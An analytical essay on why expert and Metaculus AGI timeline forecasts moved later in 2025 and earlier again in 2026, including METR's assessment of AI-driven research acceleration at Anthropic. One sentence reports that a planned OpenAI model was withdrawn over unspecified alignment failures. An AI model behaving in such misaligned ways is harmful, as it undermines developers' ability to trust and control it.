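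| Forecaster | Date | AGI median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2025 | 2027 | No change since December 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | Feb 2025 | 2028 | A forecasting argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's view of progress in 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
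| Kokotajlo | Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | The group's new model |
| Lifland | Dec 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's first model; high scores on RE-Bench |
| Lifland | Apr 2025 | 2031 | Early dates from the finished model |
| Lifland | Jul 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model; "downlift" |
| Lifland | Nov 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| Lifland | Jan 2026 | Jan 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |

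"Downlift" almost certainly refers to a trial that METR published that July, in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers.

Kokotajlo's median moved 41 months later in about twelve months, if a forecast that gives only a year is read as the middle of that year. The passage of time without AGI explains at most about a year of that if he gave AGI a constant chance of arriving, and less if he thought it unlikely to arrive in 2025. Lifland's median moved 42 months later in the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026. Elapsed time therefore explains a smaller share of these moves than of the shift to later dates on Metaculus.

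The comparison looks different from an earlier starting point. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so his expected wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. In January 2026 it was nearly five years. He was therefore more pessimistic than just before the first reasoning model in September 2024, when he expected to wait less than three years, but about as pessimistic as in late 2022. Lifland had become less pessimistic since mid-2024, because his median was already 2035 then and he ended up with the same date and a wait two years shorter.

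Lifland also changes his forecast often. Between January 2024 and April 2025, his median went from 2038 to 2035, then 2032, then 2031. Scaled by the square root of time, those changes imply a typical move of about three years over seven months, and from April to November his median moved back by four years. But the previous changes all brought the date closer, which looks more like a trend than noise. Kokotajlo had given the same year for two years, so any move to a later date was unusual for him.

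### News about AI and corrections to a model

Early in 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to 2031. Both were responding to the same work, not just to the general excitement about o3. Lifland and Jurkovic were developing a method called benchmarks and gaps, which estimates when AI will reach top scores on a benchmark and then adds time for the skills the benchmark leaves out. This work persuaded Kokotajlo to move his date later. Lifland moved his earlier because the group's model gave earlier dates than he had expected.

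Kokotajlo added that he was probably open to the argument because of events such as the pretraining slowdown, in which training larger models on more text brought smaller gains. So even his most theoretical change was partly a response to news.

AI Futures Project's own accounting most clearly separates new evidence from corrections. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), posted on 31 December, replaced the model published with *AI 2027*. Both models start from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. They extend the trend to the point where AI could take over an AI company's coding, and they allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

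With Lifland's median estimates for every input, the old model could give January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", which codes as well as a company's best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. The new one gives December 2031. The group breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year later |
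| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automatic | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of this shift, about an eighth, came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old estimates implied. Even that figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result, which was for the time horizon at 50% success, because the forecasting model uses the horizon at 80%. The group says modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

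The two-year item includes a mistake. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would also improve twice as fast from then on. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the group hadn't noticed that its equations left this out. The old model also overstated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

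A correction like this is a good reason to move a date later, but it isn't a discovery about AI in 2025, since someone could have found the mistake in April. It would still be a mistake if AGI arrived next year, so fast progress can't show that the group was wrong to fix it. Fast progress can show that the corrected model has other errors that make its forecast too late.

There is plenty of room for those. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains why he expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and an ordinary exponential never gets there. His model therefore lets each doubling take less than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take

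$$d + dr + dr^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}.$$

With a first doubling of 5.5 months, $r = 0.9$ gives 55 months and $r = 0.95$ gives 110. (The real model measures progress in computing power and efficiency instead of months, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the result is to $r$.) Both values fit past data almost equally well. Lifland chose his mainly by judging how much harder tasks of one length are than tasks of another, and he calls the shape of this curve one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree wildly about how capable AI must be to automate coding.

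Kokotajlo reports that switching to a plain exponential, with his other estimates unchanged, makes his forecast for full coding automation five years later, at 2034. That one uncertain choice shifts the date by more than he lengthened his timelines in all of 2025.

He didn't fully believe the model either. His intuition was that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he moved later because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He also wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to move earlier in his next update. A consistent forecaster would have made that update immediately, so either he hadn't finished updating or he was being deliberately cautious. In April 2026 he did move his forecast earlier, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

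### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had said in advance what fast progress would look like. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant, by August, a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success, near-top scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified without extra computing power per question, and perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

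Progress was a bit faster than usual, with no large jump. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt thought this might be a one-time gain from o3, followed by a return to the historical rate. He had also seen companies greatly expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and finish several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He thought that if either were going to cause a sudden leap, it plausibly would have by then.

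His forecast is for AI that can fully automate AI research and development, a different milestone from the AGI of either Metaculus question.

| Period | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% |

His probability for the earliest period fell by ten percentage points, and his probability for each of the other two rose by five. His median moved only from the start of 2033 to late 2033 or some time in 2034, which understates how much he changed his mind about the next few years. Drift explains very little of the ten-point drop. If he had given 2% to the months that had already passed, removing them would have lowered the earliest period's probability only from 25% to about 23.5%.

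In his new forecast, Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, which puts month-long tasks at 80% success about four years away, in the second half of 2029. He then allowed about two years to automate research engineering fully, and between three months and a year and a half for the rest of AI research, which gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Reaching month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would require the time horizon to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance.

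Greenblatt moved later after a year of above-average progress because he had given real weight to much faster progress. By the rule that Carlsmith describes, an expected improvement that fails to appear should lower the estimate. Greenblatt also thought steady progress made it less likely that AI had nearly stopped improving after GPT-4, which should raise the chance of automation by 2033. He judged that this didn't outweigh the lack of faster progress, so his estimate for 2033 fell by a net five points.

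One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair worry about GPT-5, but it applies less to the doubling times, which cover several models.

### Wiblin's explanation, and his doubt about it

The previous three forecasters give unusually explicit numbers. Wiblin tries to explain the wider change of opinion in 2025 with three technical reasons.

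The first reason is that reasoning models' skill at maths and code transferred weakly to other work. Companies trained the models on these subjects because a computer can check the answers. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users ask for. The models improved greatly at maths and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had moved his own forecast later, since it seemed to close off one route to sudden progress.

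Wiblin, drawing on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them work longer on each question. Increasing that time from zero to a minute was feasible, but increasing it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use would need more chips than exist. Some of the growth in METR's time horizon was also expensive, with certain AI agents costing hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

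That left reinforcement learning itself, which companies pay for once instead of with every question. It is very inefficient because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, not which steps helped. Ord estimates that it might yield a millionth as much learning per unit of computing power as training on existing text. Wiblin concludes that another thousandfold increase was out of reach with the available chips.

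Some of these arguments depend more on new information than others. Weak transfer was new information, because nobody knew in January 2025 how far the training would carry over. The limit on thinking time follows mostly from the number of chips in the world, which anyone could have looked up when o3 came out. Wiblin also mentions older worries that people discussed more in late 2025, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job the way a new employee does. A forecaster who had already allowed for that problem had no reason to move their forecast later just because others were discussing it.

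Some of Wiblin's own evidence weakens the argument about cost. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and matched that score a year later for $11 per question. If the price of the same performance can fall 400-fold in a year, methods that are too expensive today may soon be affordable.

Wiblin isn't confident in his explanation. Each method that companies have scaled up has eventually brought smaller gains, and each time they have found another. Doubts about further gains from thinking time and reinforcement learning therefore justify later dates only if no new method is ready to replace them. Wiblin says the fundamental unknown is whether one is ready, and he describes the changes in opinion as "noisy swings in sentiment" around fairly steady progress.

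### FutureSearch's fifteen forecasters

FutureSearch compared fifteen forecasts between about 2023 and April 2026. Thirteen are from individuals, one is from the Metaculus community, and one is FutureSearch's own. The shared definition of AGI is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

From 2023 to early 2025, most of the named forecasters moved their AGI forecasts earlier, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025 the direction reversed. FutureSearch lists the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford as moving later, in addition to Kokotajlo and Lifland. Benjamin Todd, who had written a long case for AGI by 2030, was the only one to move earlier.

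This count is weaker evidence than a comparison with coin tosses would suggest, because forecast dates drift later by default, and we'd expect several people to move later even if nothing had happened. Todd's move is more informative because he went against the drift. To learn anything from the others, we need to know how far they moved beyond the drift, but FutureSearch rounds the timing too coarsely to subtract the drift well. For example, some of its "late 2025" updates date from January 2026.

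FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Jurkovic's median went from three years away to four, which is a real change because the wait grew. But the same passage gives his forecasts as 2028 for a superhuman coder and the end of 2029 for AGI, so comparing those two dates mixes two milestones.

The sample has problems beyond its loose definition. FutureSearch chose its forecasters partly because it thinks they have the best track records, and someone who privately kept the same date all year had little reason to write a post about it. Amodei runs an AI company, so his public dates may reflect commercial interests as well as beliefs. The sample also contains few long-standing sceptics. Wiblin cites an article by Helen Toner saying that critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had shortened their forecasts from several decades to about ten years, so a broader list might have shown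 a less uniform swing.

### How newspapers made the change look larger

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of AI doom. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, reports that his date for AI that codes autonomously moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gives 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives much the same dates.

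The old and new dates are different statistics. 2027 was the year the scenario's writers considered most likely, or close to it (the mode). The new dates came from running the model with a median value for each input. Forecasts of AGI have long right tails, so the mode comes well before the median. If the wait follows a lognormal curve with median $M$ and spread $\sigma$, the most likely wait is

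$$M e^{-\sigma^2}.$$

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was about 3.25 years away. With a spread of 0.7, the most likely wait (the mode) is two years, which gives April 2027. Comparing the mode with the median would show a 15-month delay even if he hadn't changed his forecast.

The newspapers also presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. As AI Futures Project points out, its website displayed those results by default, and Lifland expects later dates than Kokotajlo. Measured consistently, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030.

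The error was still appearing in October 2026, when Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his "median" for AGI from 2027 to 2034. That seven-year shift is nearly three times the real change since publication, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence, not AGI.

The group shares some of the blame. It called its scenario *AI 2027* and concedes that it didn't display its old medians prominently. Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024, that the median had moved later by the time they published, and that rewriting the story around a later year would have taken a lot of work. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by one of the scenario's co-authors, did warn readers with its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Both newspaper stories even quote Kokotajlo saying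 that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published.

### Separate judgements or a shared mood

The evidence that these forecasters really changed their minds is fairly strong. The same people moved their forecasts later, by more than the passage of time explains, and gave their reasons in writing. Greenblatt could point to specific results that hadn't appeared. Kokotajlo first moved his forecast later in February 2025, when the crowd's forecast on the strong question was the earliest it had been since 2023, so he wasn't following the crowd at that point.

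These forecasters are much harder to treat as independent. Three of Kokotajlo's four moves trace back to other forecasters on FutureSearch's list or to work he shared with them: the argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, the conversation with Greenblatt, and the joint model. FutureSearch's team adapted the first AI Futures model before *AI 2027* came out. Thomas Larsen, who is also on the list, co-wrote the scenario. So five of the thirteen individuals and FutureSearch itself have direct links to one small project or, in Greenblatt's case, to its lead author's reasoning. Nearly all of the detailed arguments also depend on METR's time horizon, and Kokotajlo says he is "quite nervous" about relying on it so much.

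If METR's measurements are sound, ten forecasters can reasonably draw the same conclusion from them without merely sharing a mood. Their agreement shows that the measurements are persuasive, but it adds little evidence that the measurements are accurate.

Mood could still have influenced which errors people looked for. All four groups of changes in the AI Futures breakdown delayed the date, and a team that feels its model is too optimistic may search harder for mistakes that made the date too early. Lifland did make one large change the other way, raising the chance of faster-than-exponential growth from 45% in the old model to 90% in the new one. That makes a purely one-sided search less likely, though most of the other inputs remained guesses.

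Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many other people had moved their forecasts later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. He also cited the inertia of the real world, which is a reason to expect slow social change but not necessarily late AGI. Some of these people may have revised their view of AI's effects more than their view of when it would match human abilities.

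Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic, Greenblatt, Amodei and Wildeford are the six individuals known to have moved their forecasts later in 2025. Their changes probably reflect two or three independent judgements. That is enough to reject the idea that the Metaculus forecast moved later in 2025 only because different people were forecasting, but not enough to show how much of the move came from people changing their minds. Most of the move had happened by 9 August, too early for Greenblatt's reaction to GPT-5 or Lifland's change to 2035 to have caused much of it.

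## 2026: the forecasts move earlier again

In January 2026 Kokotajlo said he expected his next update to move his dates earlier, and the 2 April update did. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that his median for an automated coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians both moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. This reversed a little under half of the 2025 shift, when each had moved 41 or 42 months later.

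Most of their reasons concern METR's time horizon. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the new version showed faster growth. Three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that makes his forecast about six months earlier. So perhaps a third of the change in his forecast came from a judgement about one model, and most of the rest came from measurements.

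FutureSearch found that everyone on its list who revised a forecast between January and April also moved it earlier. This count is more informative than the 2025 count because these people moved against the drift, though their judgements were no more independent than before.

They changed their minds partly because AI did so well on large programming jobs that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon at 50% success was about 20 times longer on these jobs than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be only about four times longer, and took the error as a reason to expect faster progress that year.

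By August the dates had nearly stopped moving. AI Futures Project described its timelines as only slightly shorter than in April, though it had changed its method. It now relied mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put this factor at 2, thought an automated coder would need about 20, and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. The time remaining is then

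$$5\,\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which gives May 2028, almost exactly his April date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, because the new method doesn't require anyone to decide what time horizon an automated coder needs.

The August update also made the group's forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had already assumed there would be none. For the others, the new condition could explain a small part of any shortening of their timelines between January and November.

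### The autumn fall on Metaculus

The strong median on Metaculus had also moved earlier at the start of the year, from November 2033 in January to September 2032 in mid-March. It was February 2033 in June and October 2032 in July, about where it had been in March, after four months of rapid progress in AI coding. The weak median kept moving later, from February 2028 in February to August 2028 in July, or about one month per month.

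The two questions cover little of what impressed Kokotajlo. The strong question's only programming criterion is a benchmark of interview-level problems, and the weak question has none. Someone could have become much more optimistic about automated coding without changing their mind about robots or *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even if users agreed with Kokotajlo, the median could also have lagged because they were slow to update their forecasts, as they were after o3.

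By 26 October, the median was 8 November 2030 for the strong question and 3 September 2027 for the weak one. The table compares those readings with the 20 June copy of Metaculus because the July readings lack quartiles.

| Change from 20 June to 26 October 2026 | Strong question | Weak question |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 12 months earlier | 2 months earlier |
| Median | 27 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
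| Upper quartile | 56 months earlier | 28 months earlier |
| Median, compared with the no-news date | 31 to 34 months earlier | about 14 months earlier |
| Typical change if moves persist | 11 months | 5 months |

The no-news date for the strong question comes from the same steps as before. About 3% of the June curve's probability lay on the 128 days that passed, and removing it puts the median between June and August 2033. For the weak question, the table uses the rule of thumb that the date drifts by one month per month.

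The strong median fell by about three times the typical change if moves persist, and by nearly five times if they cancel, in which case the typical change is seven months. The fall was therefore more than twice the typical change on either assumption, while the 2025 lengthening met that test only if moves cancel. The forecast chance of AGI by November 2030 rose from a little over 35% in June to 50%, although elapsed time alone would have lowered it slightly. Compared with what it would have been without news, the chance rose about 15 percentage points, against a rise of eight or nine points after o3 and a drop of about ten points in 2025.

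The fall more than cancelled the lengthening. The October 2026 median was November 2030, only seven months later than the February 2025 low of April 2030, although 20 months had passed between the two forecasts. If forecasters had learned nothing after February 2025 except that AGI hadn't arrived, their October 2026 median would have been between May 2033 and April 2034. The published median was at least two and a half years earlier.

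Newcomers probably can't explain all of it. Metaculus rounds the strong question's forecaster count to 1,900 in both June and October, so fewer than 100 people joined. Two to five people a week had joined over the previous ten months, which suggests about 60 newcomers. If all 60 forecast after everyone else, they carried half the weight. To explain the shift alone, they would have needed to give AGI an average chance of about 65% by November 2030, assuming the others stayed at 35%. If an equal number of existing forecasters renewed their forecasts over the same period without changing their view, the newcomers would have needed an average of almost 75%. A few enthusiasts give probabilities that high, but newcomers as a group probably don't. The weak question's rounded count rose from 1,700 to 1,800, which allows for almost 200 newcomers, so its fall is weaker evidence that anyone changed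 their mind.

The weak question's headline median of September 2027 still includes the quarter of its probability that lay on dates already past. Someone who is sure that no system has qualified yet, but accepts the rest of the curve, would have a median between June and October 2028.

Another Metaculus question suggests that users don't reconcile their forecasts across questions. In October, the median forecast of 357 users was that superintelligence would arrive 28.1 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for strong AGI. But a superintelligence should be able to assemble a model car, as the strong AGI question requires. Medians don't strictly add, and the questions had different forecasters, but the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into differences of a few months between these dates.

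### What could have caused the fall

The fall happened sometime between July and 26 October, a period with a lot of AI news. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. In early October, thezvi's *AI #188* covered Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. AI systems also produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and then answers to hundreds of other open problems.

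Some news gave forecasters reason to expect AGI later. OpenAI withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Metaculus forecasters are predicting when AGI will actually arrive, so they should allow for a slowdown. The medians still moved earlier, so views about technical progress may have changed more than the dates did.

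We can't separate these causes using the table of readings. The strong median took several weeks to adjust after o3, so by late October it probably reflected most of the September news and less of the October news. METR's report on Anthropic caused none of the drop, because it appeared ten days after the last surviving reading. Without later readings, we can't tell whether the drop lasted or whether the report moved the medians earlier still.

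### METR's report on Anthropic

METR had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to test scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

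The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Before METR added the newest ones, Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7.

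METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI helping with research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. It saw no sign of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its final view.

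Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about data that METR says support several interpretations.

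The parts that remain public are also consistent with a much smaller acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's estimates under other analysis choices, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would mean that part is real.

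Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises two further problems that METR mentions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. However, automating more research tasks could speed progress further. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

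Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this roughly as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had been more cautious. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it didn't believe in August that its models had reached the threshold. In its November filing for a stock market listing, it said that it might reach the threshold imminently.

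### The AI Futures forecast of November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced a much larger revision than the one in April. The post's subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It concerns two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027.
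- Top-expert-dominating AI is the group's name for AGI as it defines it. The authors give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group about the pace of AI, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030. In January, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. By November, each gave at least a 35% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028, which is at least seven years before Lifland's January median.

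The authors calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure. Research also depends on computing power, so a 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace requires a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

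They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
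| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because several of the methods start from data about one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's employees overestimate their own productivity, or its index exaggerates recent progress, several of the forecasts should all be later.

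The forecast in the last row comes from a small set of unusual simulations. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different inputs, and its authors kept only those that matched the new estimate. Fewer than one run in 25 reached that pace under Kokotajlo's inputs. When data are this unlikely under a model, either the model or the data is wrong. The authors mostly concluded that the model was wrong, but hadn't worked out why. When they added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May, the forecast date moved later.

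The smaller estimates would have been much closer to what the model predicted. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is about 1.3-fold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026. So Anthropic's progress was either close to what a careful sceptic expected or far outside it, depending on which models the index includes. The authors posted quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

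In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward early automation of AI research but only moderately toward an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it is superintelligent. A twofold speed-up without a computing bottleneck counts against economists' strongest claims that a lack of chips for experiments will hold research back. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and finding the best new methods may still require ever-larger training runs. The distinction matters for AGI dates because the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 requires only that current trends continue, while top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also requires progress to stay very fast once AI has taken over the research.

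### Overdue updates and overreactions

Mowshowitz thinks the METR report shouldn't have surprised people so much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for its own acceleration about six weeks earlier, with Claude Opus 5.5. He made only a minor update because he had already made the large ones. In a follow-up on thezvi, he describes many of the November revisions as corrections by people who had failed to update earlier.

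Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, offered some support for this in July. He started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under each of the standard economic models he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code was as good as before, and colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

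AI Futures Project had similar evidence in August. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 and a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because employees probably overestimate their own gains. If METR is right, he discounted the surveys too heavily.

By Carlsmith's rule, someone who had believed the companies should have moved very little in November. But most forecasters had reason not to believe them fully, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a claim of accelerating progress is good for the share price. For anyone who had discounted the claim for that reason, an independent group's confirmation was new evidence, even though the group had to rely on the company's data. Treating the report as if its evidence were public and its central estimate precise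 would be an overreaction.

Mowshowitz also worries about overreaction. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and criticises people who treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. His dates are only slightly later than the AI Futures authors' dates, and they disagree mostly about how confident anyone should be.

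### How the forecasts scored

Short-term predictions test more directly whether forecasters were too pessimistic in 2025. Benjamin Todd, the only person on FutureSearch's list whose forecast moved earlier that year, scored his own and other people's short-term predictions on 24 October. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

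He had joined a panel of forecasters in August 2025, just after the strong median reached July 2032. The table shows some of the panel's predictions.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
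| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Three of the five outcomes Todd forecast fell within his ranges, and his other two forecasts were far too low. He might have been too optimistic only about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. The claimed Navier–Stokes solution came 15 months before that deadline, although mathematicians may need years to validate it.

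Todd gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated gains at low benchmark scores. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

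The scores are good evidence that the panel underestimated progress over the next year or so, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Most of the measures cover work that a computer can mark, where AI improves fastest, and a forecaster who was wrong about FrontierMath could still be right about when a robot will be able to build a model car. Todd also has an interest in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he published his misses along with his successes. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

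### The 2025 reasons, a year later

Of the reasons given in 2025 for later forecasts, the expectation that progress would return to its older pace has proved least accurate. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the doubling time at about 120 and 135 days. Both figures are shorter than Greenblatt's central estimate, but longer than the 96-day doubling time he thought was needed to reach month-long tasks by the start of 2028. He underestimated the pace, but he was right that 2025 hadn't brought the most extreme scenario.

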